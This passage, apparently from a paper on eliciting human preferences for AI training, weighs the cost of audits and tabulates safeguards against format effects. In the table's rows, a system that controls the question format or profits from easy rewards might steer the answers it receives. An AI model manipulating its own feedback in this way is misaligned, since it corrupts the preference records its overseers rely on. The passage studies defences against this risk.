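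Cost is the usual objection to doing more. Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating some items, rewording others and shuffling the order. They accept that this would be expensive for a whole dataset, so they suggest small subsets and targeted checks, but they don't specify how much checking would be enough. A natural addition would be to ask for both a choice and a rating on some of the same items. An audit with a few hundred people per format can detect a ten-point shift on a single pair of options, which gives a rough idea of the cost. Checking thousands of pairs separately would be impractical, so developers would have to pool similar pairs or concentrate on the questions where a wrong record would do the most harm.

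| Safeguard | Condition it removes | Evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed protocol | The system controls the format | Follows from the design | Less informative questions | The developers' format decides the result |
| Separate asker | The asker gains from easy rewards | Mostly reasoning about incentives | A separate score for questions | The incentive returns when developers select the best product |
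| Random formats and full logs | The system controls the format | Standard methods for survey experiments | About 390 people per format to detect a ten-point shift | The average over formats isn't neutral |
| Counterfactual learning | The answers obtained determine the reward | Proof and small grid worlds | Much to define in advance | The default format decides the result |
| Rankings that hold in every format | The learner trusts a single format | Proofs | About half of the answers on bets stay unranked | An added format can erase a ranking |
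| Separate weights for each format | The learner ignores the format | Simulations with known biases | The same options in several formats | The data don't show which weights are right |
| Help for respondents | Answers depend on the format | Experiments on stability | Time and training | The help itself can steer |
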